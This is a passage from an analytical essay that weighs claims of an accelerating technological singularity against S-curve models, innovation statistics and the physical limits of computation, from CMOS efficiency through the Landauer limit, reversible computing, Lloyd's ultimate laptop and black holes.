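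Ord cites the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI taking over the research behind Moore's law. If computing speed doubles in two years, the AI researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and computing speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord doubts that real steps can shrink like this. Improving the software around an AI model may take seconds, but training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines may take decades. If the steps have a minimum length and each one multiplies A by the same factor, growth speeds up at first, settles into a faster exponential and finally levels off at a ceiling.

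He concludes that no finite stretch of data, and so no historical chart, can show whether a process reaches infinity, because that depends on every step still to come. Suppose that something grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, the curve is roughly e^(0.05t²), which never reaches infinity, although a reader might think the early figures were heading there. The rising growth rate in the long record of computing hardware is weak evidence for growth without limit for the same reason.

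### Cities that need faster and faster innovation

Researchers have tried to measure the strength of the feedback in cities. In *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities*, Luís Bettencourt and colleagues (2007) compared cities of different sizes. In the United States, the number of new patents rises with population to the power 1.27, so a city twice as large produces about 2.4 times as many. Total wages rise with population to the power 1.12. Infrastructure grows more slowly than population. In Germany, the area of road surface rises with population to the power 0.83, so a city twice as large needs only about 1.8 times as much road.

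Bettencourt and colleagues then assumed that a city of N people spends its resources on keeping its present residents and adding new ones:

Y₀N^β = RN + E·dN/dt

The left side is what the city produces, R is the resources needed to support one person for a year, and E is the resources needed to add one more. If β is below one, as it is for infrastructure, upkeep eventually uses everything the city produces, and the population follows an S-curve. If β equals one, growth is exponential. If β is above one, as it is for wages and patents, a city large enough to cover its upkeep would reach an infinite population at a finite date.

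No city can grow infinitely large in a finite time, so resources run short first and the city stagnates or collapses. An innovation can prevent this by changing the conditions of growth and starting a new cycle, but a larger city has less time before it needs the next one. That time is roughly proportional to N^(1 − β), where N is the population at the start of the cycle and β is the scaling exponent. With β at 1.15, a city ten times as large has about 29% less time. If the first cycle took 50 years and the population grew tenfold in each one, the cycles would last 50, 35, 25 years and so on, and infinitely many would have to fit into about 171 years.

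Kurzweil treats ever faster innovation as the normal result of progress. In this model, a growing city must keep innovating faster, and the equation doesn't guarantee that it will. If innovations have a minimum length, as Ord expects, the city will eventually need the next one sooner than anybody can supply it. The model therefore gives reason for caution about the succession claim, because each new S-curve would have to arrive after a shorter interval than the last.

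The prediction is only as reliable as the estimate of β, which comes from comparing different cities at one time, not from following one city as it grows. The estimate also depends on where city boundaries are drawn. In 2015, Elsa Arcaute and colleagues tried many different boundaries for cities in England and Wales and found that β for income was often close to one. If β is exactly one, the model predicts ordinary exponential growth without accelerating cycles.

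### Modis on the ceiling above the ceilings

Theodore Modis believes that every natural exponential turns into an S-curve, and he argues that the envelope of successive S-curves always has a ceiling too. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, his chapter in the 2012 volume *Singularity Hypotheses*, he tries to estimate how much growth is left.

Kurzweil often says that a technology is approaching the "knee" of its curve, where growth suddenly becomes dramatic. Modis points out that an exponential has no knee, since it is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. He therefore takes the knee to mean the point where growth begins to have a serious effect on society. When an S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% above it, and the two soon become easy to tell apart. So a trend that still looks exponential at its knee can't be far past 13% of its ceiling. Modis also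 argues that anything below about 10% of its final size is too small to matter much, just as a seedling is still small enough for rabbits to destroy.

Three examples give similar figures. US oil production was at 7% of its eventual total in the early 1930s, when cars had almost entirely replaced horses. World population was at 8% of its ceiling around 1850, when some historians date the start of the population explosion. For transistors on a chip, he allowed at most three more doublings, which would put the chips of the time at 12.5% of the ceiling. These figures put the ceiling at 7 to 14 times the level at the knee, so the growth still to come is about ten times the growth so far.

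This calculation is much too neat, because it works only if the knee lies near 10% of the ceiling. Modis can place it there only by knowing or assuming the ceiling, which cannot be determined from early data.

His forecasts have also done badly, with growth continuing past the point where a single S-curve would have slowed it. He allowed for an eightfold increase in transistors per chip, but each of the two pieces in Nvidia's B200 has 104 billion, nearly 15 times the roughly 7 billion in the company's largest chip of 2012. He expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to reach a ceiling of 33% of the population within ten years, then stall before any new wave. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that 68% of the whole world was online in 2024. Even US oil, his model case, departed from the curve when fracking opened up new deposits,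 and yearly production passed its 1970 peak in 2018.

Modis answers that a series of small S-curves can make up a larger S-curve, or envelope, as the discovery of the chemical elements did in four phases over three centuries. In his diagram, the steps are longest and largest near the middle of the envelope and become shorter and smaller towards the end. This lets him estimate how close the envelope is to its ceiling from the length of the steps alone. He imagines a worker who loads boxes for a computer maker and notices that the product names change three times as often as they used to. By Modis's table, the technology is about 87% exhausted.

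Kurzweil would read the same boxes as a sign of acceleration. But shorter cycles mean only that T is falling, and T falls in both the curve that reaches infinity and the last row of the table of envelopes. To tell them apart, the worker would also have to know whether each new computer is a bigger or smaller improvement than the last. Modis's two published examples, the elements and the Italian railways, show that an envelope can have a ceiling, but not that it must have one or where the ceiling for computing is.

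### Kurzweil's reply

In his reply to *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, published in the same volume, Kurzweil complains that Modis takes the point about S-curves from Kurzweil's own book and uses it against him. He denies having claimed that every exponential goes on forever. He argues that the law of accelerating returns covers information technology, so car accidents, AIDS and the US economy are irrelevant to it. He also rejects the number of internet users and the number of transistors on a chip as measures. For computing, he uses calculations per second per constant dollar, and he says growth in that measure had not slowed in over a century.

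The point about measures is fair, since a count of people has an obvious ceiling and is a poor guide to how many bits they send. But Kurzweil dismisses the idea of an envelope with its own ceiling as "not relevant", although that idea is what he and Modis disagree about. He gives such a ceiling himself in the same reply, saying that the physics of computation leaves room for improvement by a factor of trillions, about as much as computing has already achieved. A trillionfold improvement is about 40 doublings, which would take about four decades at one doubling a year.

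Both men therefore believe that the envelope levels off. Modis's knee argument leaves room for further growth by a factor of ten, and Kurzweil's physics leaves room for a factor of a trillion. Modis also departs from his figure elsewhere in the chapter, where he says that Kurzweil's ultimate computer, at 10⁵⁰ operations per second, is too powerful by at least 25 orders of magnitude, mainly because nobody will want that much computing. That still allows up to 10²⁵ operations per second, hundreds of millions of times the speed of the fastest supercomputer of 2012.

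Vernor Vinge, who also comments on the chapter, thinks the important question is whether computing gets far enough to produce superhuman intelligence. Successive S-curves could get there even if their combined growth has a ceiling, provided the ceiling is high enough. This is a reasonable way to defend the forecast of a singularity, but it means giving up the claim that information processing escapes the limits of its substrates.

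### The missing milestones

Modis's other argument uses the 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet, that Kurzweil borrowed from him. He defines a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. He assumes that all the milestones are equally important, so the change each one brings is inversely proportional to that time. He fits both an exponential and a bell-shaped curve (the slope of an S-curve) to these amounts of change and uses each to predict the dates of the next five milestones.

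| Milestone | Exponential fit | S-curve fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

The exponential fit predicts a new milestone every six days by 2022. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, checks the forecasts and finds many small milestones but none comparable to the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. He concludes that the world is now at its peak of complexity and change, and that the next two milestones will come in about 2033 and 2078.

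However, the exponential that failed here relates change to the number of the milestone, not to time. Modis's fit makes each gap between milestones a little less than half as long as the one before. This is the case in which T halves and infinitely many jumps fit into a finite period. With ordinary exponential growth and equal gains, the gaps would stay the same length. The last two milestones date from about 1950 and 1995, so the next would then come around 2040. The missing milestones are good evidence against a curve that reaches infinity in the early 2020s, but Kurzweil also rejects such curves.

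It is also hard to say what counts as a milestone. Someone who thinks large language models matter as much as the internet would count at least one since 2000. Modis suggests that achievements in AI, robotics and other fields might together make up the milestone of 2033, which lets him date the same developments to fit his curve. A fair test would need new lists of milestones from people who had not seen either forecast.

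Modis admits that the original lists were also weak. One came without dates, so he supplied them. Another consisted of his own guesses, and a third was a biology professor's class assignment from the internet. He also considers that the acceleration may be an illusion caused by a bias towards recent events. A friend told him that Facebook was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. Such a bias would undermine his S-curve as much as Kurzweil's exponential.

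Some critics object to mixing the Big Bang with the invention of agriculture. Modis replies that dropping the earliest milestones hardly changes the fit. The S-curve and the exponential separate only after milestone 23, around the fall of Rome. But this means that all the evidence for a ceiling comes from the last few milestones, whose importance is the hardest to judge.

He also appeals to physics, comparing the universe to a cup of coffee with cream stirred in. The pattern is simple at first, becomes complicated as swirls form and ends up simple again, and he expects the complexity of the universe to rise and fall in the same way. That may be so, but the cup is a closed system, while the Earth receives energy from the Sun, and the comparison gives no reason to place the peak in the 1990s.

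### Has innovation already peaked?

*A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005) puts the peak much earlier, in 1873. Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology, divided the number per year by the world's population, and fitted a bell-shaped curve to the results. He then multiplied the curve by population and summed it over all time to estimate the total amount of technology there will ever be. By this reckoning, the world had reached 85% of the total in 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038.

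He means an economic limit. Engineers could dig a canal across the United States, but it would never pay, and he expects affordable projects to run out long before technology reaches its physical limits. As a check, he counted patents granted to US residents per head of population and found that the rate peaked in 1916.

Huebner's main result depends on dividing innovations by population. He acknowledges that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth, but says that population grew faster still. His figures therefore suggest that the average person became less inventive, but they don't show that technology as a whole slowed down. If each person's rate of invention stayed constant while population grew exponentially, total innovation would grow exponentially too. Huebner's figure of 85% also assumes a limit, because he chose a bell curve and any bell curve encloses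 a finite area.

Patents turned out to be poor support for Huebner's argument, because the decline he relied on has since reversed. The magazine Reason (2005) noted that the number of US patents per person fell by half between 1915 and 1985 but was back at 75% of its peak by 1999. Smart, using newer data, put it at 95%. By 2019, US residents were receiving about 500 patents per million people a year, compared with a little under 400 in 1916, though changes in patent law and company strategy make any such comparison doubtful.

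Smart did not reject the whole idea. *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (stbalbach, 2005), a discussion on the forum MetaFilter, opens with a passage from Smart's review suggesting that "human-initiated innovation" may naturally level off as incomes rise. People who already have good housing and transport turn to things like status, entertainment and social life, where innovations are harder to count. The phrase "human-initiated" leaves open the possibility that machines will keep innovating, as Smart's theory of successive substrates would predict.

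In Arthur's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), a reprint of a *New Scientist* article, the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler answered that desktop machines would one day build products atom by atom, and that no physical or economic obstacle stood in the way. More than twenty years later, nobody sells such a machine, so the technology may produce a future S-curve but can't yet be counted as evidence of one.

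Huebner suggests his data could also mean that innovation is nearing the limits of the human brain. He lists artificial intelligence among the inventions that could raise the rate of innovation again. On this reading, the ceiling applies only to one substrate, and his paper would be evidence that growth needs a successor to the brain, not that growth must end.

### Three waves of artificial intelligence

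Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, fit a stack of S-curves to the history of AI directly. Their formula adds up several logistic curves:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Each wave i adds aᵢ to the total, grows fastest at the date mᵢ and has a width set by wᵢ. The main data are cumulative counts of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023.

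| Wave | Systems added by the end | Year of fastest growth |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 1957 |
| Second | 63 | 1993 |
| Third (deep learning) | 1,665 | 2024 |

Jin and colleagues forecast that the third wave will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless a fundamental breakthrough starts another. On that forecast, the total in 2040 would be about twice the 2023 total. A separate fit to the number of AI papers on a preprint website also gives a midpoint in 2024. Jin and colleagues conclude that a technological singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

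The three-wave curve fits far better than a single exponential. On a standard score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the three-wave curve gets 168.6 and the exponential 443.7. But the log-periodic power law gets 168.9, which is practically a tie. Researchers developed this formula to describe financial bubbles, and in its usual form growth speeds up towards a critical date. The stacked S-curves fit clearly better for systems from universities alone, but for the total, a wave that is about to slow fits the data about as well as a rise that is still accelerating.

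The forecast also depends on data that stop before the third wave's midpoint. On the fitted curve, AI had completed about 42% of that wave by 2023. Its growth rate should already have fallen noticeably by then, so the data provide some information about a ceiling, but leaving out some of the newest systems would produce the same slowdown.

A count of systems is a doubtful measure of progress, since it gives a simple program from the 1950s the same weight as a large language model. The number of notable systems could level off while each new one does much more than the last. Ord similarly warns that the shape of a trend depends on the scale used. Chess programs have improved in roughly a straight line on the usual Elo rating, but Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which has grown exponentially. He also notes that the length of the computer tasks that AI systems can complete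 has recently grown exponentially or faster.

The fitted waves also give values for g and T. The ceiling rose from about 15 systems to 79 and then to 1,744, a factor of 5 and then 22. The midpoints are 36 and then 31 years apart. Both changes point towards faster growth, so if three waves were enough to establish a trend, they would suggest a larger fourth wave and an envelope that is still steepening. Jin and colleagues expect a breakthrough before the third wave runs out, as happened with the previous two. Their forecast of a slowdown therefore applies only to the third wave, and the ceiling of the whole stack of S-curves remains unknown.

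## How far can computation improve before physics stops it?

Physics limits how far computing can improve, but past growth cannot show where the envelope of its S-curves will level off. Some physical limits apply only to silicon chips, so a new substrate could pass them. Only the limits that apply to anything that computes can test the strong form of the claim that information processing escapes the limits of its substrates.

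### The limit for silicon

Nearly all of today's processors are CMOS chips (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor), which compute by moving small amounts of electric charge on and off transistors and wires. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient such chips can ever become. The three worked at Epoch AI, and their unit is one floating-point operation on 4-bit numbers. They add up two costs:

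energy per operation = (energy per switch × transistors switched) + (wires charged × wire capacitance × voltage²)

For each term they chose a range of values that the best possible chip might reach.

| Quantity | Chips in 2023 | Best possible chip |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 10⁻¹⁶ joules or more | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Transistors switched per operation | Thousands | 30 to 3,000 |
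| Wire length per transistor | About 240 nanometres | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 200 picofarads | 20 to 200 picofarads |
| Voltage | About 0.7 volts | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

A bare 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, and roughly a tenth of them switch at any step, which gives the figure of 30. Real chips need many more transistors to control the arithmetic.

Ho and colleagues then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and calculated the result each time. The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, with a standard deviation of about a factor of five. To compare this with Nvidia's H100, they divided by 16, because the circuit for multiplying numbers grows with the square of their length in bits. That gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule at 16 bits, about 207 times the H100's figure.

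Newer chips could still become more energy-efficient by a factor of about 130 for the B200 at 16 bits, and about 440 for the Blackwell Ultra, which performs 10.7 trillion 4-bit operations per joule. The gap is wider at 4 bits because real chips gain much less from using numbers with fewer bits than the 16-fold saving the study assumes.

If efficiency keeps rising by 40% a year, the remaining factor of 440 will be used up in about 18 years. The estimate of that factor is very uncertain, but an error of one standard deviation in either direction would only change the 18 years to 13 or 23.

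The limit also affects Kurzweil's preferred measure, calculations per dollar. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules, so it could never buy more than about 1.7 × 10²³ of these operations on a CMOS chip, even if the chip were free. Electricity is still a small part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years.

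The study covers only one substrate and leaves out chips that compute with light, carbon nanotubes, analogue circuits and circuits that recover their energy. It therefore gives a rough date by which a successor to silicon must arrive if the succession claim is to hold, but it cannot show whether one will.

### Wires, memory and heat

Transistors used to account for most of a chip's energy use, but wires have probably overtaken them. A smaller transistor needs less charge, but the capacitance of a metre of wire hardly depends on its thickness. Ho and colleagues found that industry figures for this capacitance did not improve between 2007 and 2022. Charging a wire of today's typical length takes about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, over 8,000 times the Landauer limit.

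Engineers have few ways around this. Making a wire thinner raises its resistance faster than it lowers its capacitance, so signals slow down. Better insulation could cut the capacitance by a factor of four at most, and the materials are often too brittle for chip factories. Spacing the wires further apart would help, but signals would then have further to travel, and even light covers only 16 centimetres during one tick of an H100's clock.

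Lowering the voltage would save the most energy, because the energy used depends on the square of the voltage. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but at that voltage its "on" current is at most four times its "off" current, and correcting the resulting errors would probably use up the energy saved.

Memory is a bigger problem, and the central estimate mostly leaves it out. Reading one bit from a computer's main memory takes about 5 picojoules, so reading a 16-bit number takes 80 picojoules, while the arithmetic on it takes only about 0.15 picojoules. A chip has to reuse each number hundreds of times before the arithmetic uses as much energy as the reading. At the CMOS limit, with memory as it is now, it would have to reuse each 4-bit number nearly 100,000 times. The estimate is therefore optimistic for any program that keeps reading new data from memory.

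Heat limits how densely engineers can pack circuits. If a cooling system can remove 100 watts from each square centimetre of a chip, that area can use at most 100 joules per second, so the most operations it can perform each second is 100 times the number it performs per joule. Stacking circuits helps only up to a point, because the heat grows faster than the surface that carries it away. Once the number of operations per joule stops rising, the amount of computing that fits into a given space stops rising too.

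### The Landauer limit

A better substrate could avoid most of these losses, but the Landauer limit applies to any system that erases information. Lloyd gives the physical reason for this limit in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000).

1. A bit can be 0 or 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before.
2. The laws of physics never merge two different microscopic states into one. The difference between the old 0 and the old 1 must therefore survive somewhere. If no other part of the computer records it, it ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules.
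3. Entropy is S = k ln W, where W is the number of possible microscopic states and k is Boltzmann's constant. The molecules now have twice as many possible states, so their entropy has risen by at least k ln 2.
4. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. So Q must be at least kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, which is about room temperature, this comes to

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

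(Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is kT without the ln 2. The slip is tiny next to their other uncertainties.)

Cooling the computer doesn't reduce the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. At a lower temperature T₁, the erasure itself releases only kT₁ ln 2 of heat, but even a perfect refrigerator needs k(T − T₁) ln 2 of work to pump that heat into a room at temperature T, so the total is still kT ln 2.

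The corresponding limit on floating-point operations depends on how many bits the circuit erases per operation. If the bare 4-bit multiplier erases one bit for each of its 30 switching transistors, one operation needs at least 8.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules.

| | Joules per 4-bit operation | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.07 × 10¹³ |
| Best CMOS chip, central estimate | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ |
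| Landauer limit, 30 erasures | 8.6 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |

On this count, a leading chip uses about a million times the minimum energy. The best possible CMOS chip would still use about 2,500 times the minimum, partly because of wires and control circuits and partly because bits have to be reliable. Heat flips a stored bit with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy barrier protecting it. If the barrier is only the Landauer limit, kT ln 2, that probability is one half. For a chip like the H100, with 80 billion transistors, to suffer only about one such flip a day, the barrier has to be nearly 60 kT, or some 80 times the Landauer limit.

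Ribosomes work much closer to their own minimum than silicon does, though far more slowly.

### Computing without erasing bits

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, which a computer does not have to do. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and outputs one, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and the gate has erased the information about which. A Toffoli gate preserves this information by taking three bits, passing the first two through unchanged, and flipping the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again to the outputs restores all three inputs.

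A long program built this way would fill its memory with leftovers from every step. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM showed how to clear them without erasing anything. The computer runs the program forwards, copies out the answer and runs the program backwards, which returns the leftovers to their starting values and leaves only the input and the answer. Lloyd compares the energy to money that the computer borrows from a battery, invests in a logic gate and pays back afterwards.

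Reversible computing could save energy long before chips get near the Landauer limit. Ordinary circuits throw away the whole charge that represents a bit, and with it thousands of times more energy than kT ln 2. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a design tool for reversible circuits, explains that a circuit can return this charge to the power supply only if un-computing the bit provides a path for it. If the circuit has lost the information it needs to un-compute the bit, it loses the charge too.

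The saving has a price in time. Charge that rushes through a wire heats it, so the circuit has to move the charge gradually. If R is the resistance, C the capacitance, V the voltage and t the time taken, then for slow charging

heat ≈ (RC/t) × CV²

Running a reversible circuit at half the speed halves the heat from each operation. *RENESIS* likewise describes the trade between speed and energy as roughly one for one. If engineers run a circuit at a hundredth of its normal speed to make it 100 times as efficient, they need 100 copies to do the same amount of work in the same time, plus extra wires and memory for the un-computing. Transistors also leak a little current all the time, so beyond some point going slower wastes more energy than it saves.

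Smart expects the use of all four STEM resources to fall together, but reversible computing saves energy by using more space, time and matter. Even if it works perfectly, it supports his efficiency claim only for energy, and a civilisation that relied on it would reach the limits on matter sooner.

### What the prototypes have shown

Working hardware is at an early stage. Vaire, a start-up in London, has built a test chip called Ice River on a 22-nanometre process, which was new in the early 2010s. In May, Kahn (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the company expected to halve the electricity needed for many computations, a claim nobody had independently verified. By August, the chip had used about 30% less energy than a regular chip for the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

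Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives "energy-recovery factors" of 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at 500 million ticks per second. The adder is the better guide to savings in computing, since the capacitors do no computing. If the factor is a conventional circuit's energy use divided by the new circuit's, 1.41 means a saving of 29%, which fits the Science News figure.

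A 1.41-fold gain is about what leading chips achieve in a year by ordinary means. Still, the test showed that a whole system, including the circuit that recycles the charge, can achieve a net gain, which had been in doubt. Hannah Earley, Vaire's chief technology officer, told eeNews Europe that the logic on the first chip was deliberately simple and unoptimised, and that the second should come closer to competing on power, speed and area. *RENESIS* addresses a different obstacle, the lack of design software. It converts an ordinary circuit design into a reversible one in any of eight styles and reports whether the energy recovered exceeds the overhead. It recommends the approach for repetitive calculations that keep the hardware busy, since a slow circuit that also sits idle would never make up for its overhead.

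Vaire says on its website that all computation will be reversible in 15 years. The evidence so far does not come close to supporting that, but there are other reasons to take reversible computing seriously. *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency*, from Sandia, an American national laboratory, argues that efficiency gains in conventional supercomputers will soon slow and that further gains would require reversible computing.

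If it can be perfected, reversible computing would remove the best-known limit on energy efficiency, but correcting errors would still take energy. According to Lloyd, a computer must use kT ln 2 of energy to expel each error, so with one error in every trillion operations the minimum falls to 2.9 × 10⁻³³ joules per operation. No known law sets a minimum error rate, so it remains open whether operations per joule have a maximum. This counts in favour of Kurzweil and Smart, but it doesn't establish that information processing escapes the limits of its substrates, because other laws limit how fast a given amount of energy can compute and how much information it can store.

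### The fastest possible kilogram

The limit on speed comes from quantum mechanics. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E needs a minimum time to change from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it:

t ≥ h / 4E

A system's energy limits how fast it can change from one state to a distinguishable one. Flipping a bit is such a change, so a computer containing energy E can perform at most 4E/h operations per second, where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The limit depends on the energy the computer contains, not the energy it uses up, so it applies even to a reversible machine that gives off no heat.

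Lloyd applied this to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. The most energy that a kilogram can contain is mc², or 8.99 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives

4 × 8.99 × 10¹⁶ / (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴) = 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second

An operation is one elementary logical step on one or two bits. Splitting the energy among many processors doesn't raise the total rate of operations, because each processor slows down in proportion to its share of the energy.

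Jacob Bekenstein found a matching limit on memory. A sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits

where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. More memory requires more energy or more room. For Lloyd's laptop the formula allows about 10⁴² bits, but only a black hole reaches this limit. By working out how many states ordinary radiation could have in a litre, Lloyd arrived at a more realistic figure of 2 × 10³¹ bits.

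These are upper limits, not designs. To use all its energy, the laptop would have to convert all its mass to radiation at over half a billion degrees. Lloyd and Ng (2004), in *Black Hole Computers*, point out that converting a kilogram of matter entirely to energy releases as much energy as a 20-megaton hydrogen bomb. Errors alone would overwhelm any cooling system. Lloyd calculates that even with fewer than one error in ten billion operations, the laptop would have to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output.

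He also considers a kilogram of ordinary solid matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus and computes through the natural forces between nuclei and electrons. It could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. That rate is a hundredth of the 10⁴² that Kurzweil allows his cold two-pound computer, but the computation would still have to be almost perfectly reversible. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off about 165 times as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun.

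### Counting the doublings

An AI chip with its board and cooling now performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second per kilogram. The ultimate laptop is 5.4 × 10³⁵ times as fast, a difference of about 119 doublings. At two years per doubling, reaching it would take about 240 years. Lloyd and Ng similarly say that, if Moore's law could continue, people could buy an ultimate laptop midway through the 23rd century.

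| Limit | What it caps | Doublings left | Years at two per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best CMOS chip | 4-bit operations per joule | 9 | 18 |
| Landauer limit, 30 erasures | 4-bit operations per joule | 20 | 40 |
| Kilogram of ordinary matter | Operations per second | 83 | 166 |
| Kilogram turned into energy | Operations per second | 119 | 237 |

Today's figure of 10¹⁵ is in floating-point operations, whereas Lloyd counts steps on single bits. If a 16-bit operation takes about 500 such steps, present computers are nine doublings further along than the last two rows show, and the time in each row should be 18 years shorter.

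A civilisation could also use more matter. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), asked how much information any civilisation could process in the whole future of the universe. They imagined self-replicating machines spreading out at nearly the speed of light, turning the matter they meet into radiation and beaming it home. Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, nothing beyond a certain horizon can ever send a signal back. The expansion also stretches and weakens the returning radiation. At most, about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules could arrive, a sixty-fourth of the energy within the horizon.

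The horizon also gives off a faint glow, which keeps the temperature of everything inside above a minimum:

T = ħH / 2πk ≈ 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin

H is the expansion rate of the universe. Dividing the energy by kT ln 2 at this temperature gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits, whatever the computer is made of. Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years for any civilisation. They do not show how they got this number, but 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ is about 2³⁹⁹, and 399 doublings from a single bit, at 18 months each, take 599 years. If computing capacity instead started at one computer performing 10¹⁵ operations per second and doubled every two years, it would use up the total after about 650 years.

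Using the whole reachable universe instead of one kilogram therefore adds only about four centuries to Lloyd's 240 years. Even this is far too generous as a forecast, because the calculation includes matter billions of light years away, and the machines could travel at most 600 light years in 600 years. But the calculation is much firmer evidence against the strong form of the independence claim than any trend line, because it doesn't depend on any assumptions about the substrate.

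### The black-hole end point

Smart accepts that ordinary matter has a final, highest S-curve and proposes black holes as the destination beyond it. He argues for this in *Evo Devo Universe?* and *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), and repeats it in *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), an essay for the website Centauri Dreams.

Smart's main reason is that a black hole would remove a delay in computing. In an ordinary computer, data spend much of their time travelling between processor and memory. Lloyd found that in a black hole, a signal takes about as long to cross the whole system as a bit takes to flip, so this delay disappears. Smart's next reason is that an intelligence near a black hole could learn faster. Clocks run slowly there, so it would see the outside universe speed up and could gather whatever information was left in very little of its own time. Black holes also merge when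 galaxies do, which would bring civilisations together without interstellar travel. Finally, he speculates that black holes may produce new universes, and that intelligence could influence what those universes are like.

The computing argument for the last stage of STEM compression is weaker than it looks. Compressing a kilogram of matter into a black hole does not change its energy, so Lloyd's limit stays at 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* puts the limit for such a hole lower, at about 10⁴⁷. Memory shrinks from 2 × 10³¹ bits to 4 × 10¹⁶, or about five million gigabytes. Communication improves, which helps with problems that a computer has to solve one step at a time, but the compression makes the computer worse for everything else.

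Getting results out of a black hole is another difficulty, because in Einstein's theory nothing leaves one. Stephen Hawking showed that quantum effects make black holes glow, and Lloyd and Ng wrote in 2004 that most physicists had come to think the glow carries processed information about what fell in, though this was still contentious. Lloyd's black hole counts as a computer only if that view is right. Smart relies on Lloyd's analysis but says in his chapter that not even information can leak back out, and calls the black hole a jail that the intelligence has chosen for itself.

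The glow also uses up the hole. Lloyd gives a one-kilogram black hole a lifetime of about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, enough for some 10³² operations, while Lloyd and Ng give it only 10⁻²¹ seconds. The lifetime depends on how many kinds of particle the hole can emit. A computer running at 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about three billion years to do 10³² operations. The hole ends by exploding in gamma rays, and reading its output means decoding them. A heavier hole lasts longer, because lifetime rises with the cube of mass. One as heavy as the Sun would last around 10⁶⁷ years, but its answers would take about that long to come out.

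Smart might reply that nobody outside needs the answers if the intelligence has moved into the black hole, but it would then have very little time. In general relativity, anything that crosses the edge of a non-rotating black hole reaches the centre within πGM/c³ of its own time, where G is the gravitational constant, M is the hole's mass and c is the speed of light. For a non-rotating hole as heavy as the one at the centre of the Milky Way, about four million times the mass of the Sun, that is at most roughly one minute. Very fast minds could in principle do a great deal in a minute, but they could not go on indefinitely. A computer that stayed just outside the edge would not fall in, but the slowing of clocks that Smart describes would slow the computer too, so it would perform fewer operations for every year that passed elsewhere.

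None of this proves that advanced civilisations avoid black holes, and Smart presents the idea as speculation. But his black hole does not support the independence claim, because he chose it as the place where computation finally reaches its physical limits.

### Thinking ever more slowly

The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a different way to get unlimited computation from limited energy. In *Time without end* (1979), he argued that life could continue forever on a finite store of energy if it kept cooling down and slowing down.

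In a simple model, a civilisation uses half of its energy in the first period, half of what remains in the second, and so on, so it never runs out. If the expanding universe cools so that its temperature also halves from each period to the next, erasing a bit takes half as much energy each time, and the civilisation can process the same number of bits in every period. Over infinitely many periods, it can therefore perform infinitely many operations.

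Dyson assumed more generally that a creature's rate of thought is proportional to its temperature T, and its use of energy to T². *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* works out what this requires. Let temperature fall with time as t^(−α). Then

total thought = ∫ t^(−α) dt, which is infinite if α ≤ 1

total energy = ∫ t^(−2α) dt, which is finite if α > ½

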